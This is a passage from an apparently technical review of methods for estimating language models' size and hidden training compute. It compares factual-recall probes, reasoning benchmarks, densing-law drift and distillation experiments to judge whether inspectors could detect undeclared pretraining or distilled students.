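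The penalty can change which of two models looks larger. Without one, Li's line gives an estimate of 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 0.54 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. With a two-point deduction and the floor, GPT-4.1 falls to 1.3 trillion and Opus 4.7 rises to 1.5 trillion, because GPT-4.1 tends to guess where Opus 4.7 declines to answer.

It isn't clear why the estimate for GPT-5.5 halved between Li's two versions. The new scoring rule is not the reason, because the revised data give 4.9 trillion even under the old rule, with a full point deducted and the floor in place. Removing ambiguous questions also made little difference. The set of models used to fit the line changed too, from 89 models to 93, but Li does not report how much this contributed.

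OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-5.5, so nobody outside the company can check which estimate is closest. Kimi K2.5's size is public, but it allows only a partial check because the model is also one of the landmarks. The first version overestimated its size by a factor of 3, while the replication and the revision missed by factors of about 1.5 and 1.4, in opposite directions. This counts against the first version. Benjamin and Lawrence took the gap between the estimates as evidence that the method is too sensitive to choices of this kind, and they did not endorse their own figure of 1.5 trillion parameters.

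In every subset of open-weight models that Benjamin and Lawrence tried, accuracy still rose with the logarithm of size, by about 15 points per tenfold increase. At a given size, newer models recalled no more than older ones. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict recall better than the parameters in use for each token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41 in the revision). Benjamin and Lawrence agree that the total is the better predictor, but they think this comparison exaggerates the difference because the numbers of parameters in use fall within a narrow range.

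An inspector can therefore trust the line more in the middle of its range than at the top. There are dozens of open-weight models to compare with a suspect model of 30 billion parameters, but hardly any to compare with GPT-5.5.

### Models that miss the line

Hidden pretraining on a larger model should produce a model that recalls more facts than expected for its declared size. An inspector therefore needs to know how often models recall this much for other reasons.

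The revised text of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* lists four models among its worst outliers. In that text, Nemotron-70B appears to be 7 times its real size, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B about 3.5 to 4.2 times, and Llama 4 Scout about a sixth. But in the paper's full table of results, the ratios of apparent to real size are 1.2 for Nemotron-70B, 0.8 and 1.6 for the two 70B Llamas, and 0.3 for Scout. The table is almost certainly right, since putting its accuracies into the published line reproduces these ratios. Nemotron-70B's accuracy of 54.9%, for example, gives about 85 billion parameters. The three 70B models are therefore not outliers. The figures in the text are probably left over from the earlier scoring, much as the abstract still quotes the first version's fit.

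The table has 100 entries for open-weight models with both an estimated and an actual size. Fourteen of the estimates are off by more than a factor of 3.2, and 11 of these are too low. Li excluded some of the worst cases from the set of 93, on the grounds that they refused too many questions or that fine-tuning had degraded them. The published error rates therefore describe models that pass this filter, which a suspect model might not.

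#### Models that appear too small

A low score is weak evidence that a model is small. Hermes 3 and Hermes 4 are fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama with 405 billion parameters, but judging by their scores, they appear to have 22 and 58 billion. A fine-tuned version of DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, appears to have 8 billion. Fine-tuning does not remove parameters, so these models must have lost access to facts, lost the facts themselves or become less willing to answer. MiniMax-M1 failed about a third of the questions in the easiest tier but answered 55% of those in tier 4, which looks more like trouble with the test's format than missing knowledge. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, appears to have 181 billion without extended reasoning and 2.2 trillion with it.

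#### Models that appear too large

High readings are rarer. Only three entries exceed the band, and two of them are the same model in different modes.

SmolLM2-360M is the outlier, with an estimated size 5.1 times its actual 362 million parameters. It scored 18% in tier 7, more than its 13% in tier 3 and close to GPT-5.5's 20%. A model this small can hardly know the most obscure facts better than moderately obscure ones. Lucky guesses are a more likely explanation, perhaps including half points for naming a common subfield. An inspector should check that a model's scores fall from tier to tier before using them to estimate its size.

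DeepSeek V4 Flash's result is harder to dismiss. The model has 284 billion parameters, but its factual recall suggests 1.5 trillion, or 5.4 times as many. Guessing doesn't explain its scores, which fall steeply from 90% in tier 4 to 78%, 44% and 13% in tiers 5, 6 and 7. Its overall accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 68.8% for DeepSeek V3, which has more than twice as many parameters. Li reached most models through an API, so a host could have raised a model's scores by silently adding web search. He argues that this is unlikely because no model answered more than 28% of tier 7 correctly.

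Anyone can count the parameters of DeepSeek V4 Flash, so undeclared parameters cannot explain why it appears to be five times its actual size. Its developer may have trained it for longer or on text richer in the facts that IKP tests. It may also have learned facts from text that a larger model wrote. IKP cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Less extreme examples suggest the same caution. GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, successive models from the Chinese developer Z.ai, have 355 and 357 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 72.2% between the two, and the estimated size more than doubled, from 479 billion to 1.0 trillion. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the estimate fell from 116 to 58 billion for the model with 70 billion parameters, and from 17 to 9 billion for the one with 8 billion. NVIDIA made Nemotron-70B by training Llama 3.1-70B further, which raised the estimate by almost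 50%, from 58 to 86 billion, without changing the model's size.

#### Two distilled models

The survey also includes two students whose teacher is known. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on text from R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. This student recalled 57.2% of the facts, against 56.8% for Llama 3.3-70B and 70.3% for the teacher. A second student of R1, built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, recalled 43.5%, slightly less than the 46.6% of Qwen 3 32B. Both students recall about as much as other models of their size and far less than their teacher, as the hypothesis predicts. Their recall therefore doesn't distinguish them from models that weren't distilled, and an inspector would have to find that they reason unusually well for their size before suspecting a teacher.

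#### The choice of facts

Some models may also fall above or below the line because of the mix of questions in IKP. In the three hardest tiers, 259 of the 600 questions are about computer scientists. Benjamin and Lawrence were concerned about this lack of variety but did not have time to investigate it.

Li's own analysis suggests that the concern is justified. He found that a researcher's citations and h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written, together explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognised them. Researchers connected with popular software were widely recognised even if they had few citations, presumably because tutorials and documentation repeat their names. Recall also depended on the kind of fact. Even for the best-known places and institutions, models answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% of questions about founding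 or opening years, which fewer texts mention.

This agrees with what Kandpal and colleagues found for trivia questions. Training a model heavily on computer-science papers and software documentation, perhaps to improve its coding, might well raise its score in the hard tiers without making it larger. An inspector would want to repeat the test with obscure facts from other fields, such as law, medicine or local history, before treating a high score as suspicious.

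### A survey of remembered references

*Predictable Confabulations* (May 2026) measured recall by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, instead of using a fixed list of questions. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service called SourceVerify checked whether each of the 8,913 references was real and correctly cited, and another model judged whether it was relevant.

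One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, so the others checked its accuracy. People rated 288 of the references, and the service agreed with 94.4% of their ratings. All its errors were failures to confirm real papers, so no model gained credit in this sample for an invented reference.

For 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the researchers fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

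Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a topic with 10,000 works, the formula gives a quality of 0.11 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.35 for one with 70 billion.

The formula explains 60% of the variance (R² = 0.599). Size alone accounts for 42%, and the number of works adds another 18%. This R² is not comparable with IKP's 0.910, because the formula predicts each model's result on each topic, from at most ten references, while IKP averages more than a thousand answers for each model. When the researchers compared size with each model's average quality, R² rose to 0.794. That is still lower than IKP's figure, though it comes from only 16 models over a narrower range of sizes.

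The survey also confirms, without relying on tiers or landmarks, that larger models recall rarer facts. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B Llama. Smaller models often recalled few distinct works. Of the nine references Llama 3.2 1B gave for political science, eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years.

A Hermes version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama did even better by this measure, with a median of 589 citations. IKP's size estimates for the two Hermes versions of that model were less than a sixth of their actual size. The two surveys may not have used the same Hermes model, but the contrast suggests that the low IKP scores reflect how these models respond to IKP's questions rather than a loss of knowledge.

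Models of the same size differ a lot in this survey too. Llama models tend to score above the general trend, and Gemma and Qwen models below it. Some pairs of equal size differ in quality by as much as 0.23, which the researchers attribute to differences in training. Within the Llama family, a tenfold increase in size raises quality by about 0.22. Two models of the same honestly declared size could therefore differ in recall about as much as two Llama models whose sizes differ tenfold. This is an extreme case, and scholarly references are only one kind of fact, but it is a reason to compare a suspect model with several others of its size.

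The researchers also used the formula to estimate how large a model would need to be to recall rare facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open-weight model in the survey, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on school dropout. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on school dropout. That is about 30 times the size of V4 Pro and more than 100 times the size of the largest model used in the fit, so the estimate is rough at best.

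### Why size does not give compute

Both surveys support the claim that factual recall rises with the number of parameters. But neither fit includes the number of training tokens, so both predict the same recall for a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens as for one trained on 20 trillion, which takes ten times the compute. Longer training may well add facts, but these surveys cannot show how many.

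*Predictable Confabulations* uses the number of works on a topic as a proxy for how often training text mentions it. This number is the same for every model, so it can show that models know more about climate change than about school dropout, but not that one developer trained for longer than another.

Suppose an inspector finds that a model appears three times as large as declared. If it is that large and was trained on the declared number of tokens, its pretraining took three times the declared compute. If the declared size is correct but the developer used more training tokens than declared, the compute could be much more than three times the declared amount, because each repeated exposure to a fact improves recall less. If the developer instead used text with more of the tested facts, there may be no hidden compute.

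The conversion from size to training compute is even less accurate for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, and the estimate from the size line is 642 billion. But its training compute depends on the roughly 37 billion parameters it uses for each token. Someone who treated the estimate as the size of a dense model and used the correct number of training tokens would overstate the training compute by a factor of about 17.

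Hidden reinforcement learning would be even harder to detect this way, because a model could receive a large amount of it and still have the factual recall expected for its size.

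## Statistical comparisons of factual and reasoning scores

Factual recall alone would probably miss hidden reinforcement learning and may miss longer pretraining, so an inspector also needs a reasoning score. The second score helps only if some models reason better or worse than their factual recall would predict. Otherwise, both scores would measure the same thing, and any gap between them would be noise.

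### Which scores rise when size stays the same

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compares IKP with four well-known tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version with more answer options. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions that demand a lot of reasoning. The fourth is SimpleQA, the closed-book test of short factual questions. Li collected the scores that developers had published for open-weight models, left out any that involved search or other tools, and fitted this formula to each test:

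score = a + b × log₁₀ N + c × months

N is the number of parameters and "months" is the release date. The constant c is the drift, or how many points newer models gain per month over older models of the same size.

| Test | Models | Drift (points per month) | R² with size alone | R² of IKP with size, same models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 | 0.520 | 0.903 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 | 0.689 | 0.900 |
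| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 | 0.705 | 0.886 |
| IKP | 93 | 0.09 | 0.910 | – |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.03 | 0.904 | 0.991 |

On GPQA Diamond, models released a year later scored about 24 points higher than older models of the same size. The difference was about 1 point on IKP and less than half a point on SimpleQA. The SimpleQA result is weak evidence because it covers only ten models, but the IKP result is similar and covers 93.

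The 24 points are probably an overestimate of how much more reasoning ability developers can now fit into a model of a given size. Developers choose which scores to publish, and questions from public tests leak into training text. Many newer models also reason at length before they answer, which the formula doesn't account for. IKP is less exposed to these problems because Li put the same questions to every model himself. Extended reasoning raised IKP accuracy by an average of only 2.3 points across 30 models that he tested both with and without it. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, but the difference in drift is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

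An inspector should therefore compare a model with others of similar size and release date. Suppose a 30-billion-parameter model scores 20 points higher on GPQA Diamond than last year's models of that size and recalls a normal number of facts. We would expect these scores from a distilled student but also, given the drift, from an ordinary model that is ten months newer. Even models of the same age are an imperfect baseline, since some of them may have learned from teacher text or gone through a lot of reinforcement learning themselves.

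### The densing law

The densing law is the claim that models need ever fewer parameters for the same ability. Benjamin and Lawrence trace it to a 2024 paper by Xiao and colleagues, which defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. A 10-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 40-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 4. From 29 open base models, Xiao and colleagues concluded that the highest density doubles about every 3.3 months. Li uses 3.5 months, which would mean the size needed for a given score shrinks more than tenfold in a year.

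Li tested whether this holds for rare facts, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Accuracy on IKP rises by 14.9 points for each tenfold increase in model size, or about 4.5 points for each doubling. If factual density doubled every 3.5 months, newer models should gain 4.5 / 3.5 ≈ 1.29 points a month at a fixed size. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Over the whole period, the densing law predicts a rise of about 42 points, while the measured rate gives about 4 points and the top of the interval about 11. The data clearly rule out the predicted rise, but recall may still have improved.

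Most of Li's checks changed the estimate little. Accounting for extended reasoning and mixture-of-experts designs lowered it to 0.07 points a month, and removing the six models with under 1 billion parameters raised it to 0.20 (p = 0.06). Leaving out the two models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 made almost no difference.

Recall did rise clearly, by 0.84 points a month, in one check where Li measured size by the parameters used for each token instead of the total. He attributes this to the growing share of mixture-of-experts models. Recall relative to declared compute is therefore likely to rise over time even if every developer is honest.

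Li describes his result as a falsification of the densing law. Benjamin and Lawrence accept the numbers but not that description. They repeated the test on the 96 dated models in the first version of the survey. They gave each developer, and then each model family, its own baseline. They also removed the landmarks and the variants with extended reasoning, and scored the answers with and without the floor. The drift stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero every time. But the densing law was never meant to cover factual recall, so they conclude only that open-weight models of a given size have not become better at recalling rare facts. That is the better reading, since the same models did improve on reasoning tests. (Benjamin and Lawrence also doubt the densing law itself, partly because its reference models were a family of tiny in-house ones.)

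### What flat recall suggests about longer training

In a footnote, Benjamin and Lawrence ask whether the densing law might simply reflect developers training small models with more and more compute. The law is based on parameter count, and a developer can improve a model without enlarging it by training it on more tokens. If so, the drift figures also show that longer training raises reasoning scores a lot and factual recall very little.

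This inference assumes that tokens per parameter rose across the models in the fit, which neither analysis measured. A rise is plausible, because the models that Kandpal and colleagues studied in 2022 date from a period when training used hundreds of billions of tokens, while one of the European Commission's examples uses 36 trillion. But a few examples do not establish a trend, and a proper test would add each model's token count to Li's formula.

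Suppose tokens per parameter rose tenfold over the period, which at a fixed model size means ten times the training compute. If longer training caused all of the drift in IKP accuracy and nothing offset it, the extra tokens added about 4 points, or 11 at the top of the interval. Ten times the parameters would add about 14. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the 90% band around the size line extends about 8 points in each direction, so an inspector who looked only at factual recall would probably not notice that a developer had secretly trained such a model for ten times as long.

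Recall may also appear flat because newer models decline to answer more often, even if they have learned more facts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of IKP's tier 5 questions, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Overall accuracy was 51.1% for Sonnet 4 and 72.6% for 3.7 Sonnet. Neither model is open-weight, so they did not affect the fit, but a similar rise in refusals among open-weight models could hide a real gain in knowledge.

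The change in scoring rules provides a partial check on whether newer models have become more cautious. The first version of IKP rewarded models for declining questions they would probably get wrong, and the revision does not. If newer models had mainly become more cautious about answers they were unsure of, the drift should look better under the old rule than the new one. It was −0.10 points a month under the old rule and 0.13 under the new one. This is only weak evidence against growing caution, because the two versions used different sets of models and both estimates are close to zero. The comparison is also of little use for detecting models that refuse questions they could answer correctly, since such refusals lower the score under either rule.

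Alternatively, the extra tokens may have contained few rare facts. If developers mostly added code, mathematics and synthetic exercises, recall stayed flat because of the text they chose, and secret training on text rich in facts might still be detectable in recall scores.

If longer training really has so little effect on recall, released models support the suggestion from Roberts and colleagues' experiments that a small model trained on very many tokens can look like a distilled student.

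### How much variation is left for a contrast

Factor analysis and the related method of principal component analysis look for such patterns across many tests. The analyst makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescales the columns so that every test has the same spread. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores on which the models differ most. It usually gives every test a positive weight, so it works as a measure of general ability. When it does, the second component has to give some tests positive weights and others negative ones, because it must be uncorrelated with the first. If knowledge and reasoning vary partly independently across models, a later component should give positive weights to tests of one and negative weights to tests of the other.

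*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) was an early use of this idea. It derives a small number of capability measures from ordinary benchmark scores and relates them to training compute, allowing model families to differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. A model could therefore score higher than its declared compute predicts just because its family is efficient. To rule that out, an inspector would need other models from the same family whose compute is not in doubt.

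With only two tests, the shares are easy to work out. If the scores have a positive correlation r, the general component accounts for (1 + r) / 2 of the variance and the contrast for (1 − r) / 2. The R² values in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* are enough to put limits on r. Among the 30 models with GPQA Diamond scores, the correlation with the logarithm of size is √0.520 ≈ 0.72 for GPQA and √0.903 ≈ 0.95 for IKP. The correlation between the two tests must then lie in this range:

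r = 0.72 × 0.95 ± √((1 − 0.520) × (1 − 0.903)) ≈ 0.69 ± 0.22

So the correlation r between IKP and GPQA is between 0.47 and 0.90. The general component accounts for 73% to 95% of the variance, and the contrast between factual recall and reasoning accounts for the remaining 5% to 27%. The same calculation for IKP and SimpleQA leaves only 1% to 4% for a contrast, though it uses just ten models. The two factual tests agree more closely with each other than IKP does with GPQA, which is necessary for a profile of factual and reasoning scores to be diagnostic.

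Not all of that 5% to 27% is useful to an inspector. Some of it is measurement error, and some comes from release dates, because GPQA scores, unlike IKP scores, drift over time. The shares also depend on which models are in the sample. When sizes vary widely, large models beat small ones on both tests, which makes the general component look bigger than it would among models of the same size.

### Profiles from a single model's answers

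Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that factor analysis gives different results whenever researchers add models to the sample. They point to two analyses, a few months apart, that found different factors. They instead rate the questions first and then measure each model separately.

They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand a question can make, including five areas of knowledge and separate scales for logical and quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, rating each demand from 0 (absent) to 5 or more. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

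To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions at each level of that scale on which no other demand is higher. They plot the share of correct answers at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of the 3,785 selected questions correctly, and its ability was 4.3. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower that share to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. An inspector could therefore compare models even if they had answered different mixes of easy and hard questions.

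The 15 models in the study included four Qwen-based students of DeepSeek's R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Knowledge scores depended mostly on size and were lower for the small and distilled models. Models that reason at length, even the 7-billion-parameter student, did clearly better on logical and quantitative reasoning. They were also better at picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, at working out what other people think, though only about 300 questions tested that last skill. Across all questions, the 14-billion-parameter student answered 69.8% correctly, slightly more than the 405-billion-parameter Llama's 68.3%.

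The hypothesis predicts this profile for a distilled student, but the study cannot show that distillation caused it. It did not include the original Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned, so the results do not show how much the students gained from R1. All the students also reason at length before answering, while most of the other models do not. OpenAI's o1, which Zhou and colleagues list as not distilled, has the same strengths in reasoning. A high reasoning score could therefore come from a teacher or from the developer's own reinforcement learning.

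The knowledge scales are also a poor substitute for a test of long-tail facts. They cover understanding of concepts in fields such as medicine and history, and the method does not fully separate knowledge from reasoning. A question rated 4 for both natural science and logic still counts toward the knowledge score, because neither demand is higher. A model that reasons well can gain knowledge credit on such questions, which would make a distilled student's factual gap look smaller than it is. An inspector could use these scales to measure reasoning, but should measure factual recall with a closed-book test of rare facts.

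## Distillation experiments: what a student takes from its teacher

The surveys do not show how a distilled student would have performed without its teacher. Researchers can find out by training two copies of a model on the same text, one with a teacher and one without (the same-size control).

Comparing the student with its teacher, instead of with the control, mixes the effect of distillation with the effect of size. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) reports enough scores to make both comparisons for students with about 1.5 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a large set of general trivia questions, one of the larger teachers answered 75.8% correctly, the students about 54%, and the control, a small model trained without a teacher, 56.7%. About 19 of the roughly 22 points between teacher and students therefore also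 separate the teacher from the control, and distillation accounts for fewer than three.

Comparing a student with its teacher is useful to a company that wants to replace the large model with the student. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that a student can match its teacher's headline score and still lose other abilities, such as handling rare cases, and that developers should report these losses. An inspector who suspects distillation needs to compare the student with the control instead.

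### Logit distillation with a same-size control

He and colleagues used OLMo-2, a family of open-weight models whose developer also published the training text and intermediate versions. This allowed them to add a teacher at two stages. In pretraining, the students started from random parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. In mid-training, a shorter stage on carefully selected text, the students had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained on another 60 billion. Both stages used the same mixture of web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, mathematics and instructions. The teachers were OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, all fine-tuned to follow instructions.

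The students minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

loss = (1 − α) × error on the actual next token + α × distance from the teacher's probabilities

Setting α = 0 gives ordinary training, which serves as the control. He et al. also tried values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, with two measures of distance. Forward distillation mainly penalises a student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while reverse distillation mainly penalises it for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The factual tests were TriviaQA, SimpleQA and Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. Four of the six reasoning tests were mathematical.

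In pretraining, moderate forward distillation with every teacher improved both reasoning and factual recall over the control. Recall declined when the teacher's weight was high, especially with reverse distillation. In mid-training, reasoning still improved, but none of these settings beat the control on recall.

The table gives average scores in percent for mid-training at α = 0.5, before and after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn such a model into an assistant. All the models had the same post-training, without a teacher. The switching method is a variant that He and colleagues designed to protect recall.

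| Mid-training | Teacher | Recall before post-training | Recall after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (control) | None | 30.3 | 27.5 | 26.1 | 38.5 |
| Forward distillation | 7B | 29.0 | 27.4 | 36.1 | 45.7 |
| Reverse distillation | 7B | 28.5 | 27.2 | 38.8 | 44.4 |
| Switching method | 7B | 29.3 | 28.2 | 44.7 | 50.6 |
| Forward distillation | 13B | 29.0 | 28.4 | 31.9 | 42.4 |
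| Reverse distillation | 13B | 28.6 | 28.0 | 37.0 | 45.1 |
| Switching method | 13B | 29.3 | 28.9 | 42.1 | 48.0 |

Before post-training, students trained with standard distillation scored 1.3 to 1.8 points lower than the control on recall and 6 to 13 points higher on reasoning. On average, the students learned fewer new facts than the control rather than forgetting old ones. Recall was 27.2% when mid-training began. Over the 60 billion tokens of mid-training, the control gained 3.1 points, while the forward-distilled student with the 7-billion-parameter teacher gained 1.8, a little under 60% of the control's gain.

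Most of the deficit comes from TriviaQA, where that student scored 2.8 points below the control. On SimpleQA, which has more obscure questions, it scored 8.4% against the control's 8.7%. The standard error of a score near 9% on 4,326 questions is about 0.4 points, so this difference could easily be chance. An inspector who tests only rare facts might find no deficit in a model this small, because both the student and the control answer few of the questions correctly.

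On multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, the distilled students outscored the control. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, forward distillation raised the MMLU score from 43.6% to 49.5%. A student can score higher without knowing more facts, because a model can often eliminate wrong options by reasoning, or may just have become better at following the format. An inspector who used MMLU to measure factual knowledge could therefore conclude that a distilled student knew more than its control, even though it recalled slightly less.

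He and colleagues repeated the experiment with the SmolLM2 model family, using a student with 360 million parameters and a teacher with 1.7 billion. The results were noisier, but distillation again improved both recall and reasoning in pretraining. In mid-training, it again improved reasoning but reduced recall.

### Why recall grows more slowly in mid-training

The larger teachers recalled many more facts than the student, so gaps in the teachers' knowledge can't fully explain the student's deficit. He and colleagues attribute it to the teacher's uncertainty about particular tokens. They measured this uncertainty by entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. The teachers' predictions had lower entropy on mathematics and instructions than on web pages and encyclopedia text. Within each kind of text, their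 predictions were also more often correct where entropy was lower.

The researchers then sorted the factual questions into five equal groups by the teacher's uncertainty about the first token of the answer. By the end of ordinary pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the most certain group and only 5% in the least certain. This student was pretrained without a teacher, so distillation did not cause the difference. The same facts are hard for both models, perhaps because they are rare. When mid-training begins, the teacher is unsure about most of the facts the student still has to learn.

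A simplified version of their calculation shows why this matters. Let s be the probability that the student gives to the right answer and t the probability that the teacher gives to it. The training signal that pushes the student toward the right answer is then:

without a teacher: 1 − s

with a teacher: 1 − s − α(1 − t)

This leaves out the temperature, a setting that flattens both models' probabilities. Suppose the student gives the right answer a probability of 5% and α is 0.5. Without a teacher, the signal is 0.95. With a teacher that gives the right answer 90%, the signal is 0.90. With a teacher that gives it only 5%, the signal is 0.475, half of what it would be without a teacher. If the student gives the right answer 70% and the teacher gives it 10%, the signal is −0.15, and training makes the student less likely to answer correctly.

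He and colleagues measured about half the ordinary signal for the least certain group. That figure depends more on their choice of α than on any property of teachers, because 1 − α of the ordinary signal remains when the teacher contributes nothing. At α = 0.3, the student would have kept about 70%.

In pretraining, the teacher helps the student learn easy facts it doesn't yet know. Forward distillation beat the control on the two groups of facts where the teacher was most certain, and the advantage disappeared as the teacher became less certain. By mid-training, the student has already learned most of those facts. He and colleagues suspect that the mid-training deficit may also appear late in a long pretraining run, but they did not test this. Their pretraining students were trained on only 100 billion tokens, while commercial developers may use trillions, so it is unclear whether a student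 distilled through a full pretraining run would end up above or below its control.

### The switching method and its variants

If the teacher's uncertainty causes the recall deficit, distilling only where the teacher is certain should remove it. The switching method applies reverse distillation to the 20% of tokens on which the teacher is most certain and ordinary training to the rest. It produced the best reasoning scores in the table, but its recall deficit was still 1.0 points, compared with 1.3 under forward distillation.

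The remaining deficit probably comes from how the method weights the tokens. It gives the distilled fifth of the tokens as much total weight as the other four fifths, so each ordinarily trained token counts for less. When He and colleagues weighted all tokens equally, recall rose by about a point, to roughly the control's level, while reasoning fell by 5.4 points. Another variant replaced the teacher's probabilities on the selected tokens with its single most likely token. This raised recall to 30.6%, slightly above the control, and lowered reasoning to 38.3%. Both variants scored more than 12 points above the control on reasoning, so a developer can distil a model in mid-training and get a large gain in reasoning with essentially no loss of recall.

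Post-training also narrowed the recall gap for the standard methods. It lowered every model's recall, but the students lost less than the control, which lost 2.8 points. After post-training, the students of the 7-billion-parameter teacher were within 0.3 points of the control under standard distillation and 0.7 points above it under the switching method. All the students of the 13-billion-parameter teacher scored above the control. An inspector normally sees a model only after post-training. By that stage in this experiment, the students' factual deficit had mostly disappeared, while their reasoning advantage of 4 to 12 points remained.

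### Less copying of training text

Other experiments found that distillation had a much larger effect on verbatim memorisation, the ability to reproduce training text word for word. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million passages from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. They trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the same passages, one by logit distillation from the teacher and one in the ordinary way. They counted a passage as memorised only if the model, given the first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly.

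The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the control 0.17% and the student 0.07%. The control had therefore memorised 2.4 times as many passages as the student, and 2.1 times as many on text from Wikipedia. The student also memorised less than the control in two other model families. Yet the student predicted new text slightly better than the control did. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher could reproduce and the control could not, the student reproduced only 18.

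Singh (2025), in *From Teacher to Student*, also found that distilled students reproduced less of their training data than controls, using GPT-2, an older family of small models. With 120 million parameters, the distilled student reproduced 10% of its training responses, compared with 33% for the control. With 760 million parameters, the figures were 47% and 52%, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the models.

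These results show a halving of verbatim copying, which does not imply a halving of factual recall. A model can know who composed the Enigma Variations and still fail the copying test because a single token differs from the original page. It can also pass without knowing any fact, for example by reproducing a standard legal notice. The passages that Borkar and colleagues' models memorised were unusually repetitive and predictable, so they are a poor sample of rare facts. A fact can also appear on many pages in different wordings, so a student that copies none of those pages may still learn it. In He and colleagues' experiment, recall after standard distillation was only 4% to 6% lower than the control's.

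Borkar and colleagues also compared logit distillation with training on text the teacher wrote. The two students memorised about the same amount overall, but the one trained on the teacher's text picked up 2.7 times as many passages that only the teacher had memorised. Training on a teacher's text can therefore pass on specific content that logit distillation mostly does not, which matters for trace distillation.

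### Fine-tuning on text that the teacher wrote

In an early experiment, students imitated their teacher's style but not its factual accuracy. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Human raters judged the resulting models competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that the fine-tuning text did not cover well.

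The students in that study learned from ordinary chat replies. Today's students mostly learn from long reasoning traces, and this kind of training might damage a model's recall of facts it already knows. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five students from DeepSeek and Qwen, along with the models they were trained from, on SimpleQA and TriviaQA without giving them any documents. The average of the two scores fell for all five students, by 0.4 to 9.6 points, with a median drop of 2.0. SimpleQA scores fell by 2.3 to 5.0 points for four students and rose by 0.1 for the fifth. TriviaQA scores fell for three students and rose for two.

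Yao and colleagues' comparison is weaker evidence than He and colleagues' experiment, although the deficits are larger. They compared released models, and the developers changed more than the source of the training text. They also had no second copy fine-tuned on a similar amount of text from another source, so long fine-tuning of any kind might have caused the deficits. One of these students, DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model, lost 5 points on SimpleQA but none on IKP.

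Yao and colleagues think the students mostly failed to retrieve facts, and forgetting during fine-tuning did not seem to explain the losses. Some students repeated the same faulty line of thought in different words until they settled on a wrong answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found more false answers from reasoning models, including students of DeepSeek's R1, on three other tests. It also traced most of the errors it examined to incorrect reasoning steps. If the facts are still in the parameters, a different prompt might recover them, and a low score would be weak evidence of what the model has stored.

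Reinforcement learning without a teacher can also reduce recall. In Yao and colleagues' study, TriviaQA scores fell by 6 to 30 points in three models trained only with reinforcement learning. Scores rose on both tests in four models that were fine-tuned on traces and then trained with reinforcement learning. A factual deficit in a strong reasoner therefore does not show that it had a teacher. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) warns that these 12 comparisons cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the data, rewards and training method all changed together. To separate these effects, researchers would have to start from one model and change one thing at a time.

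#### Traces about facts

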